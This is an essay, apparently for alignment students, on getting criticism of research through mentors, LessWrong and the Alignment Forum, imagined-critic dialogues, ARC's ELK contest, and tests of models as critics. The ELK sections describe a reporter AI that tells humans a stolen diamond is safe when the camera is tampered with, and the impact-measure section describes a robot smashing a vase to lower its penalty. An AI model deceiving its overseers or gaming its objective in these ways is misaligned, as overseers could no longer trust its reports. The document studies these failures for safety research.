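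These experiments were about sarcasm and humour, which matter less in a technical argument than definitions do. Listeners also got about a quarter of the messages wrong, so speaking doesn't guarantee being understood. In *The closeness-communication bias* (2010), Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues argue that closeness can lead people to overestimate how well they communicate, so even a mentor and student who have worked together for six months should probably still paraphrase each other.

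It is less clear whether writing reduces the effects of status. Dubrovsky, Kiesler and Sethna (1991) had groups with one high-status member make decisions both face to face and by e-mail. In person, the high-status member dominated and was more often the first to argue for a choice. These differences shrank by e-mail, where lower-status members went first more often. That should help prevent the cascades that start when a senior person speaks first. But Weisband, Schneider and Connolly (1995) found that status differences persisted in typed discussions when people knew who had the higher status.

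Comments in a shared document usually carry the commenter's name, so the second result seems closer to what a junior reviewer faces. A mentor can recreate some of the first result by collecting comments on separate copies or by commenting last. For instance, Barnes commented on Ngo's earlier draft two days before Yudkowsky commented on the later one.

### When to talk and when to write

A student with a half-formed idea should probably talk to someone before writing a draft. Half an hour is enough to discover that two people mean different things by "oracle", and an idea is easier to abandon when nobody has written it up. Both people should write down their views and credences beforehand, as in double-crux.

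Written comments become more useful once the draft has a full argument, because reviewers can check each step, look things up and take a few days over a difficult point. The author should ask reviewers how probable they find each main premise, in case they disagree somewhere unexpected, and which premises they would have chosen instead.

After that, a short call can address the objection that most affects the conclusion. For Soares and Carlsmith, this would have been whether dangerous systems would disempower humanity, and timelines could have waited. One person should then write the outcome into the document and let the other correct it, as Yudkowsky corrected Cotra's summary of his position. Comments on wording can wait until the end, since the call may lead to some paragraphs being cut.

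The evidence for this order is weak because it comes mostly from three documents that people chose to publish, and nobody reviewed the same draft both ways. The case for using both written comments and live conversation, in either order, is stronger because they have different weaknesses. A programme such as MATS could test the order fairly easily by giving a random half of its fellows a call before written comments and the other half a call afterwards, then counting the serious objections raised in the first month.

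## Forum comments on newcomers' posts

A student who has nobody to read a draft can post the argument on LessWrong, where any researcher may notice it and reply. But the moderators have to accept the post first, and nobody is obliged to reply, whereas people who comment on a shared draft have usually agreed to read it.

### Getting past the moderators

LessWrong's moderators review every new user's first post and first comment before they appear. In the *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, they ask newcomers to make the main point clear early, reason in probabilities and show that they know what people on the site have already said about the topic. They hold posts about AI to a particularly high standard because so many newcomers now want to write about it.

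Moderators usually explain why they reject something, and they list it on a public page without the author's name so that others can check their decisions. *[New] Rejected Content Section* gives their standard reasons, which include introductory-level AI content, muddled reasoning, and arguing against a position without making clear who holds it. The team thinks this should make newcomers less afraid to post, since a note from a moderator hurts less than downvotes from a crowd. It still advises them to start with something short. Someone with a half-formed idea can ask about it in a monthly open thread, where the bar is much lower. The site has also limited new users to three comments a day until they earn more karma, so a new author with five critics can't reply to each of them separately on the same day.

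Nobody seems to have counted how many newcomers' posts receive a substantive comment, and the closest figures are for the moderators' workload. In mid-2025, Raemon estimated in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting essays about a profound process they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. A colleague's table showed an average closer to 8, up from less than 1. The moderators were handling about 30 new users each morning, and Raemon thought they probably rejected more than three-quarters for AI-written text, which would mean at most seven or eight a day got through.

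By early 2026, Raemon was seeing fewer of those essays and more reports of machine-learning experiments, which sounded plausible but didn't explain why the result would be interesting. The moderators disagreed about whether a couple of these reports were legitimate. A conceptual argument is presumably even harder to judge quickly, and a beginner who explains a good idea badly may look much like one who has no idea.

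### Text written with AI

Until March 2026, LessWrong told people not to post in the typical style of an AI assistant. Moderators enforced this fairly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on established ones. Under the rules they announced in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, any text that a model wrote or substantially rewrote must go in a block labelled with the model's name, even if a person edited it afterwards. Authors don't need a label if they use AI only to find facts, arguments and examples, or for light editing. Software scores every post and automatically rejects those that look too much like unlabelled AI text, whoever wrote them. Even if a newcomer labels all the AI text, moderators are unlikely to approve a first post that consists mostly of it.

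The moderators want a reader who asks "Why are you so confident of this?" to be talking to someone who actually holds the belief. This is a good reason on any forum, but it is stronger for learners, because if a model supplied the argument, commenters will correct the model's reasoning and the student won't find out what was wrong with their own.

Neel Nanda objected to the new rules. He dictates his drafts, has Google's Gemini turn the recording into prose that imitates his style, and then edits the result. He thought he would have had to label several of his most widely read posts, which readers might then have skipped. A moderator replied that people, including some users with high karma, are surprisingly bad at judging whether they stand behind AI-edited text. But the moderators were happy with Nanda's posts, and all four of his examples had scored zero on their detector. They offered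 to check other heavily edited posts before publication if authors asked. Nanda got his answer by objecting in the comments, which a first-time poster is less likely to do.

Another user argued in one of Raemon's threads that labels measure the wrong thing, and included an AI-written version of the comment as a more concise alternative. Raemon found that the AI version left out the interesting parts. For example, it recommended "a signal of epistemic quality" without mentioning that finding such a signal was the whole problem. The user reread it critically and agreed. They said it had looked good enough at first glance that they forgot to check it as they would their own writing.

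### Votes and membership

Readers vote posts and comments up or down according to whether they want to see more like them. A vote counts for more if other users have upvoted the voter's own writing. Readers can also vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, so they can reward a good argument for a conclusion they reject. Posts don't have this second vote. If a newcomer's post ends up with three points, the author can't tell whether readers thought it was wrong, found it dull or never opened it.

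Weighting votes by standing makes sense if established users are better judges, but it is easy to overdo. Suppose an established user's vote counts eight times as much as a newcomer's. If newcomers are right 65% of the time, Nitzan and Paroush's log-odds rule justifies this only for somebody who is right 99.3% of the time:

8 × ln(0.65 / 0.35) = 4.95 = ln(0.993 / 0.007)

If newcomers are right only 55% of the time, the established user needs to be right just 83% of the time to justify the heavier vote. The case for heavy weights therefore depends on newcomers being little better than chance and on past upvotes measuring accuracy, though they may only measure popularity.

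The Alignment Forum is more selective. According to its 2021 FAQ, even people who work on alignment professionally may not qualify for membership. The forum is likely to offer membership only after several members are excited to see someone's work. Non-members can submit a post, which appears on LessWrong while the forum takes up to three days to decide whether to accept it. A rejected author gets at least one sentence of explanation. Members can also promote posts from LessWrong, and the moderators take it as a good sign if several members are already discussing a post.

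Outsiders can find this frustrating. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a doctoral student working on interpretability describes applying twice in 2020 and never hearing back. A co-author who was already a member eventually contacted a moderator he knew, and they posted from the co-author's account. The student couldn't reply to comments on the post, despite being listed as an author. LessWrong's team apologised and said this was a bug. It added that members are more like curators than authors, because each can promote anybody's work, and that most people with posts on the forum aren't members.

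### Turner's impact measure

Alex Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018) drew the kind of criticism a newcomer might hope for. Turner, the doctoral student who dreaded harsh comments, had only recently started working on alignment, and his claims were ambitious. He thought he had found a formula that would keep an AI's effects on the world small and remove much of its incentive to protect itself and acquire resources.

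An impact measure is a penalty for changing the world too much, so that an AI with a badly chosen goal does only a little damage. Turner's idea was to look at what the AI would be able to do afterwards. In simplified form, one picks a set of other goals and compares how well the AI could achieve each of them after an action with how well it could after doing nothing:

penalty = average of |ability after acting − ability after doing nothing|

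Suppose a cleaning robot could achieve three other goals to degrees of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 if it waited, and 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 if it took the building's master keys. The penalty for taking the keys is the average change, (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.3, even though the robot hasn't broken anything. Sweeping the floor would barely change the three numbers, so its penalty would be close to zero.

One commenter questioned what a test of such a measure could show. The test used a gridworld, a small simulated environment made of squares, with an obstacle in the agent's way. An agent that avoids gaining abilities will leave the obstacle alone, which is correct if people put it there to stop the agent but wrong if it is just clutter. The commenter pointed out that the gridworld contained no information about where the obstacle came from, so no agent could learn to behave correctly in both cases. Another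 gridworld had the same problem.

The commenter also drew attention to what Turner meant by "doing nothing". Turner compared each action with doing nothing from that moment on, but one could instead compare it with a world in which the AI had never acted. For example, a robot might have the job of taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Under the second comparison, an intact vase counts as an impact, because the vase would have broken if the robot had never acted. The robot could collect its reward and then smash the vase to reduce its penalty. Under Turner's comparison it has no reason to, because once the vase is off the belt, it stays intact if the robot does nothing.

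Someone who only reads the thread can apply both points to other proposals by asking whether a test could distinguish good behaviour from bad, and what the author is comparing the AI's actions with. They can ask both questions without having an opinion on whether impact measures are promising.

In a later discussion about impact measures, one participant responded to researchers' hope for a measure that worked without any knowledge of human values. The participant thought this might be impossible, since it is hard to filter out irrelevant changes automatically, but argued that it didn't matter much because an impact measure is useful as long as it is easier to design than an AI that learns everything people value. Without that second point, the comment might have led a beginner to abandon the topic.

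Turner followed his post with *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation*, which had a simpler formal definition, less notation and new experiments. In a footnote, he wrote that he suspected one strange result came from how the agent had learned, not from the measure itself. He later confirmed this, updated the paper and kept a link to the original. He also came to think that he had explained his main insights badly in the 2018 post. He spent much of a year thinking about his mistakes as a teacher, then began a new series of posts to fix them.

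Another researcher wrote a mostly negative review of Turner's post more than a year after it appeared, when LessWrong users were reviewing the best posts of 2018. Few mentors would return to a student's first proposal that late. The reviewer felt somewhat bad about the review, because Turner had already criticized the post himself, but thought readers needed outside opinions because authors can have a distorted view of their own work.

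It is unclear how much the comments contributed to Turner's revisions. He was also an unusual newcomer, with a formal proposal that other researchers could test. People tend to remember threads like his, which makes the typical thread seem better than it is.

### Attempts to guarantee a review

Even established authors can't rely on getting comments. Adam Shimi (2021) announced in *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review* that he, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret would review Alignment Forum posts in depth, and asked for suggestions. Charlie Steiner offered a post that had never received any feedback. Gordon Seidoh Worley couldn't tell whether people had ignored his post on a method for choosing safety work because they disagreed, found it too obvious or had some other reason.

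John Wentworth suggested that authors who are confident in an idea should be able to invite attacks on it by writing "come at me bro". He offered five of his own posts and said that "this seems true but not useful" would be a fair objection. He didn't want this to be the default, because people also need somewhere to discuss ideas whose details are still wrong. Beginners would also benefit from saying at the top of a post whether they want help with a rough idea or the best argument that it fails.

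In the group's second review, Jérémy Perret examined Abram Demski's proposal that AI should learn norms from feedback that nobody can fully trust. Demski's main example was language, which people learn without a perfect standard to copy. Perret objected that language has no single correct use, since journalists and novelists follow different rules, so an AI can't get steadily closer to one ideal. He also thought that a technical section belonged in a separate post and didn't show why Demski's requirements were necessary for safety, though a later post addressed this.

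The review is useful to a beginner because it first restates the proposal and then distinguishes a problem with an example from a problem with the idea. Perret still found the research direction promising. However, Demski was already an established theorist, and it took three people to produce and approve the review. The series seems to have stopped after this review.

LessWrong's team later tried to encourage reviews through the site's annual review of older posts. In the discussion under *Review AI Alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review*, Rohin Shah doubted that this would work. He expected reviewers to repeat familiar disagreements about whether the work was worth doing, but he would find comments on the details more useful. He also thought reviewers would need better judgment than the authors to catch their mistakes. Someone replied that reviewers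 only need to make different mistakes from the authors, which is right in principle and is why a second mentor helps. Shah accepted the point but still didn't expect reviewers to catch much.

Shah gave authors feedback, but mostly in private and mostly on papers. He estimated that making it public would take perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to write for people with very different backgrounds and hold himself to a higher standard. So some of the best criticism reaches only people who already know the critic. Another participant proposed a journal that would pay reviewers and return a first review within two weeks. Others had proposed journals before, but none of those plans had gone ahead.

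Help with drafts has lasted longer. LessWrong offers free feedback to any user with at least 100 karma, and originally it also promised to find an expert in the author's subject if necessary. By 2025, requests went to a single professional editor, Justis, who says in *PSA* that he aims to reply within about a day and will comment on anything from typing errors to whether the argument makes sense. Users praise him, and in four years the site had asked only one person to slow down their requests. An editor like this can tell a student that a paragraph is unclear, but is less likely to know that others have already tried the idea. The karma requirement also excludes most people writing a first post, although the team has considered exceptions.

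### Does approval reward agreement?

Some people in the field worry about a loop in which research counts as good if high-status researchers like it, and people gain status by producing research that counts as good. Turner, by then an experienced researcher, reported something similar. Several times he had convinced someone that one claim was true and that it implied a second, unpopular claim, but they still didn't believe the second.

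Receiving upvotes makes a user's own votes stronger, and existing members' enthusiasm helps decide who becomes a member of the Alignment Forum. A newcomer who agrees with established users could therefore gain influence faster than an equally good one who doesn't. Nobody has shown how large this effect is, and it would be hard to measure because established users may dislike a post for good reasons.

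The established researchers also disagree with one another. Shah remarked that one has to look within a particular camp to find work that might be uncontroversial. A newcomer may therefore be able to win approval by joining a camp, even if no single view takes over the forum, but this is a poor way to develop independent judgment.

Defenders can reply that seniors face public criticism too. Evan Hubinger's *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021) set out a hopeful plan, which Yudkowsky and others disputed in the comments. The post had 43 points, and Yudkowsky's top comment had 39. A comment by Edouard Harris, who was much less well known, got 28, more than any of Hubinger's or Yudkowsky's replies to it. Hubinger also answered a comment by Quintin Pope that had only 2 points. In the comments, a junior researcher could join in without interrupting two famous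 people, as they would have had to do in a private meeting.

This is good evidence that prominent researchers can't control what others say about them. It is weaker evidence that newcomers get a fair hearing, because people read a well-known researcher's post whether or not they like it, while a newcomer's unpopular post may get little attention.

One remedy would be for judges to compare pairs of anonymous proposals point by point, but somebody would have to organise that, as ARC did when it ran a contest for outside proposals. Forums could more easily hide names and scores for the first day or two. They could also add an agreement vote to posts, so that authors at least know when readers valued an argument but rejected it.

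### What a thread can do for a student

A forum thread may attract a specialist whom the student's mentor has never met, so it is a good way to find an earlier attempt at the same idea, a counterexample or an ambiguous definition. But threads are prone to cascades, in which commenters follow earlier opinions, because they can see previous comments and how many votes each one got.

Commenters also have no duty to come back, so a critic may never see how a student repaired the flaw they found, whereas a mentor will probably ask about it at the next meeting. The student can make a response more likely by replying in the same thread with the old claim, the new claim and one specific question. "Does this handle your counterexample?" takes a minute to answer, while "Any further thoughts?" could take an hour.

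The public record can benefit an author who revises openly, as Turner did. But like a published dialogue, it preserves a beginner's confusion, so a student with access to a mentor should probably show the mentor an idea before posting it.

The mentor can also help the student judge whether critics who agree with one another reached that view independently. If nobody replies, the student shouldn't conclude much from it, since the same thing happened to Steiner. The student could send the central claim to one researcher who has written about the problem and ask whether it is wrong, already known or just hard to follow.

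## Writing both sides: dialogues with an imagined critic

A student who gets no replies can write both sides of the exchange. Several alignment researchers invent an opponent, write down the opponent's objections and try to answer them. This needs no second person, and it spares the student the embarrassment of asking a mentor a stupid question. The weakness is that the writer may invent an opponent who is easy to beat.

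### Amber, Coral, Alfonso and Beth

*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017) is a dialogue by Yudkowsky between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a computer security professional. Amber doubts that security needs to be a separate subject. Coral distinguishes ordinary paranoia from a security mindset. Someone with ordinary paranoia imagines how an attacker might get in and blocks each route, for example by encrypting the file of users' passwords. Someone with a security mindset tries to make the system depend on fewer assumptions, for example by storing only scrambled versions of the passwords, so that a thief gains less by stealing the file.

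In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber asks how much this matters for a very new kind of system. Coral calls it "serious business" if the designers would have to invent their own best practices. Yudkowsky thinks powerful AI is such a system. MIRI lists both dialogues as background to his 2021 conversations.

*The Rocket Alignment Problem*, which MIRI published in 2018, takes place in a world where people build rockets but don't understand orbits. Beth worries that a rocket pointed straight at the Moon won't reach it, and she wants to study trajectories before anyone launches. This puzzles Alfonso, just as MIRI's work on idealised mathematical problems puzzled many people.

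These dialogues work well as explanations. When Alfonso says he doesn't understand, the reader sees the misunderstanding corrected, much as students learned from watching somebody else get tutored. The dialogues are weaker as tests of Yudkowsky's views, because Amber and Alfonso raise only the doubts he chose to give them.

Real readers were harder to satisfy. One thought that ordinary paranoia and the security mindset were probably two ends of a continuum. Yudkowsky had treated rules requiring digits and symbols in passwords as a sign of shallow thinking, but the same reader suggested more mundane explanations. For example, programmers can check for a digit much more easily than they can measure how guessable a password is, and they mostly want to finish the feature.

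Another reader rewrote the rocket dialogue so that Beth had to explain why a rocket that missed the Moon might destroy the world, and Alfonso called this alarmist. Someone replied that the analogy was only about the kind of work alignment needs. That is a fair defence, but it means the dialogue shouldn't make anyone more worried about AI.

Sometimes the imagined critic has a real counterpart who can answer. In December 2021, Yudkowsky published a dialogue in which a speaker called OpenPhil defended Open Philanthropy's report, which forecast AI progress by comparing computers with brains. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that month. According to MIRI's summary, he said the report was meant as a soft upper bound on when AGI would arrive, rather than a single best guess, and didn't assume today's deep learning would be enough. He also thought that an earlier forecaster,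 the roboticist Hans Moravec, looked good in hindsight.

Yudkowsky and Karnofsky could argue about Moravec for a long time, but the other two points concern what a report was meant to say, so Yudkowsky could have checked them by sending Open Philanthropy a draft. Shah did this when he e-mailed his summary of the 2021 debate to both debaters, remarking that conversations are much harder to summarise accurately than blog posts or papers. A student can do the same by asking a mentor, "I think your objection is this. Is that fair? What is the best objection I've left out?" These questions should be fairly easy to ask, because the student isn't disagreeing with anyone yet.

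### A critic who has to describe a failure

ARC uses a stricter kind of imagined critic. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes ARC's research as a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train an AI, and a breaker, who has to describe a specific case in which that method fails.

Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. But the video might look good because a thief has tampered with the camera. To predict that video correctly, the AI presumably has to represent the tampering internally. Christiano and colleagues want to add a second part, the reporter, which uses this hidden knowledge to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The problem is how to train the reporter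 to be honest.

In the first round, the builder suggests training the reporter on easy cases. In these cases, a weak AI runs the vault and people can see exactly what happened, so they can reward the reporter for correct answers. The builder hopes the reporter will also be honest in cases people can't follow.

The breaker describes a reporter that predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. The person is right in every training example, so this "human simulator" scores as well as an honest reporter. When a stronger AI later fakes the video, the human simulator will answer that the diamond is safe.

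For the second round, the builder needs training examples in which someone watching the video would be wrong but the trainers know the truth. So a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then supplies the correct answers. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator exploits number 9, while a colleague watching the video thinks only of 12, 17 and 90 and sees no sign of tampering. A reporter that copies the colleague gives a wrong answer, and training corrects it.

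The breaker answers with a reporter that imitates a far more thorough watcher, who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter catches everything a human operator can do and again gets a perfect score. But an AI might tamper with the camera using a fact about transistors that no human knows. Even the most thorough human watcher would miss this, so the reporter would too.

The builder has repaired the fault the breaker found, but the breaker points out that the repair depends on people being able to think of every trick. A reader can try to guess the next move before reading on. The builder proposes using AI assistants to teach people the missing science, and the breaker replies that this might take far more computing power than training the original AI.

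In the breaker's story, the reporter must give a plainly false answer to a question as simple as whether a diamond is in a room, and the AI must understand the question and know that the answer is false. The builder can ask for more detail and try to show that the story contradicts itself. Both players may leave details vague only if they could fill them in when asked.

These rules make a weak critic easier to spot. Readers can check whether the human simulator would get full marks even if they distrust ARC, whereas they have to judge for themselves whether Coral is wiser than Amber. The same people still play both sides, though, so a method that survives has been tested only against the failures they thought of.

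The breaker also doesn't have to show that a failure is likely. Christiano and colleagues defend this by arguing that a method that relies on people outsmarting AI could stop working suddenly, with little time to replace it. They add that simple imaginary cases let them test ideas quickly, without waiting for experiments. But they may reject a method that would have worked on every AI anyone actually builds. A student who uses the game should therefore write down how likely they think each failure is, and keep a list of rejected methods that might be good enough in practice.

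### ARC's contest

In early 2022, ARC invited outsiders to play the builder. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any method that handled all the counterexamples published so far, so the breaker would need a new one to defeat it. The top prize of $50,000 was for an idea that ARC hadn't considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new insight to break.

Entrants could email a rough outline and, if ARC had time, receive a short verdict. The sample replies ranged from "This qualifies" to "This definitely doesn't qualify". In between, ARC might name an issue the entrant had to address, or say it couldn't easily understand the proposal. Under the heading "Ask dumb questions!", ARC also promised to try to answer every clarifying question in the comments.

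The first round covered proposals submitted before 14 January. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports a final count of 197 proposals, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. About one proposal in six won a prize, but none won the top prize.

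A good example is Sam Marks's winning idea that trainers could penalise reporters whose answers jump when the world has barely changed. Suppose a thief repeatedly puts up a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the diamond, taking half as long each time. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up too fast for the camera to catch. Almost nothing in the room has changed since the ninth attempt, so an honest reporter gives almost the same answers, but the human simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe".

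ARC replied that the trainers would have to measure how much the world had changed by looking inside the AI, which might represent the world in something like sentences. Adding "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning. An honest reporter's answers would then also jump after a small change inside the AI, and the penalty might favour the human simulator.

ARC was surprised by how many entrants had similar ideas, most of which it had already considered. The 197 proposals were far from independent, since entrants had presumably all read the same report explaining how ARC thought about the problem, so the overlap may be only weak evidence that ARC had criticized its own work thoroughly. Several proposals did contain tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC.

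Most entrants got their explanation from the results page, where ARC sorted about 90% of the proposals into families and gave counterexamples for each. This feedback is less personal than a mentor's comments, but more useful than a low score on a forum, because it shows which step fails. Authors can also respond to it, as one entrant did by writing a rebuttal of an argument ARC had made against their idea. ARC admitted that it had applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest and had no doubt made mistakes, which it didn't have time to correct.

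Karnofsky's *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* says that the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire. Karnofsky had never read a machine learning textbook, but his own proposals would have won $15,000 if he had been eligible. He had discussed the report with ARC before it came out, though, so he wasn't a typical beginner. A better example of a beginner doing well is a person who won an award after about a month on LessWrong.

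### How to become a better breaker

In *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, Mark Xu, who co-wrote the ELK report, explains how to practise. He describes theorists as working much like experimenters, with thought experiments and toy examples as their data, and thinks people are wrong to imagine them waiting for a brilliant insight. In his account, a theorist decides what should happen in realistic cases, works out what that implies for simple ones, proposes a general method, and looks for a case where it does the wrong thing.

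Xu usually spends a day or two on one of these activities and would start to worry after about three days without switching. He also expects to point to new examples or methods every few days or weeks, and just feeling that he understands more doesn't count. Soares's team at MIRI sometimes went months without finding out that a direction was unpromising. A rule like Xu's might have made them ask sooner whether it was, although Xu is describing a different kind of research.

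Xu's most frequent question is "Can I be more specific?" The claim that a sorting method is fast enough is hard to refute. If the claim is that it sorts n items in fewer than 2n log₂ n comparisons, anyone can try it on a list of four items and see whether it needs 16 or more. Xu is equally strict with the breaker. When a method seems intuitively broken, he keeps going until he can state exactly why.

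One of his toy examples simplifies the vault to two cameras:

camera 1 shows a diamond = the diamond is there OR somebody has hacked camera 1

camera 2 shows a diamond = the diamond is there OR somebody has hacked camera 2

A reporter that outputs "safe" whenever both cameras show a diamond will be wrong if somebody has hacked both. If a single hack controls both cameras, then "the diamond is there" and "somebody has used the hack" have the same effects in the toy model, so nothing could tell them apart. Xu asks what the toy model has left out, rather than concluding that the real problem is impossible. An obvious candidate is that a real hack also affects things other than the cameras.

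Xu says that most of his advice came out of long conversations with Christiano, so he seems to have learned to play the breaker partly by talking to a real one. A student who has never heard a good objection may find it hard to invent one, but transcripts can help. After reading ten of Yudkowsky's objections, for instance, a student could write the objection Yudkowsky would probably make to the student's proposal.

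### Experiments on arguing with oneself

Julia Zavala and Deanna Kuhn tested the value of written dialogue in *Solitary Discourse Is a Productive Activity* (2017). They gave 60 undergraduates information about two candidates for mayor of a troubled city. Half the students wrote a dialogue between supporters of the two candidates, and half wrote an essay about the candidates' merits. Everyone then wrote a television advertisement for the candidate they preferred.

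The students who had written a dialogue mentioned more of the city's problems and more of the candidates' plans in their advertisements, connected the two more often, and criticised the plans more. Afterwards, fewer of them treated knowledge as a set of facts that people can know for certain. Zavala and Kuhn measured how much the students considered, but not whether they chose the better candidate. They also gave the students both sides' positions, which a researcher with a new idea would have to come up with.

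How people try to be fair may matter. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston, in *Considering the Opposite* (1984), gave students who supported or opposed the death penalty two studies to read, one suggesting that it deters murder and one that it doesn't. Some students were told to be as objective as a judge or juror, and they still thought the study supporting their own side was better. Others were told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result, and this largely removed the bias.

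A researcher replying to an imagined critic can ask a similar question: "Would I accept this reply if somebody used it to defend a proposal I dislike?" This is more useful than the instruction "be fair to your critics" because it gives the author a specific test to apply.

### AI models as critics

A student in 2026 can also ask an AI model for objections, as often as they like and without worrying about the impression they make. The student doesn't control what the model writes, which removes one weakness of an invented critic. It is less clear whether the model can identify which objections matter.

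Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can tell good safety research proposals from bad ones. They had a model write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart.

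The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the same proposal as that researcher 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would score 77%. With only 92 pairs, each model's score could easily be off by ten percentage points. Still, general ability doesn't seem to be enough, since Baig and colleagues note that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near 50% despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 and found two newer models near chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*).

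The 77% makes human judgment look more reliable than it usually is, because Baig and colleagues deliberately chose pairs that people were likely to agree on. The fuller results show how often a researcher agreed with the two who had scored the same proposals but belonged to the other discussion pair:

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
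| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before any discussion, experienced researchers agreed barely more often than chance, and discussion didn't increase their agreement overall. It seems to have helped only where people were strongly confident afterwards, and that result comes from just 65 comparisons.

The recordings of the discussions help explain this. In about a third of disagreements, somebody had misread the proposal, both researchers found it confusing, or one of them didn't know about earlier work. A conversation can fix these problems quickly. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. An hour's discussion of 15 proposals was unlikely to settle those differences.

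The researchers also had only about six minutes to read and score each proposal the first time. A commenter on *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

Some of the models' mistakes are easy to work around. Their preferences shifted by up to 25 percentage points when Baig and colleagues showed the same two proposals in the opposite order. The models also gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 matched the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals were written for different questions. Given its overall score, it must have matched them on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs in which both proposals were written for the same question. Hiding the question improved the models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. A student who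 wants to compare two ideas should therefore ask a model twice, once in each order, and leave out the question the ideas are meant to answer.

Models do much better when they can measure whether an idea works. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy, that existing tests can measure. The best methods significantly reduced all ten and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours.

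Conceptual research has no such score, and TASTE doesn't test it directly, since all its proposals were for experiments. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* tests models on how quickly papers gather citations, but citations are a poor substitute because researchers who share a mistaken view will also cite one another. Baig and colleagues mention a closer match, a 2026 dataset by Emery Cooper and others in which experts rated conceptual arguments, though it also relies on the experts being right.

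Today's models may be better suited to finding flaws than to choosing between proposals. When a model says that an idea is weak, the student has to trust its judgment, and TASTE gives little reason to do so. But the student can check each step of a specific counterexample, such as a reporter that gets a perfect score in training and then lies, whoever thought of it, and loses a few minutes if it is bad. The best request is therefore the one ARC makes of its breaker: "Describe a specific case in which this fails."

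The student should write their own objections before asking a model for any, for practice and because a long, fluent list from a model makes it tempting to stop thinking. They will then have to decide which objections are serious enough to change the project. A mentor is probably still a better judge of that than a model, but it makes sense to ask two, because the researchers in TASTE rarely agreed.
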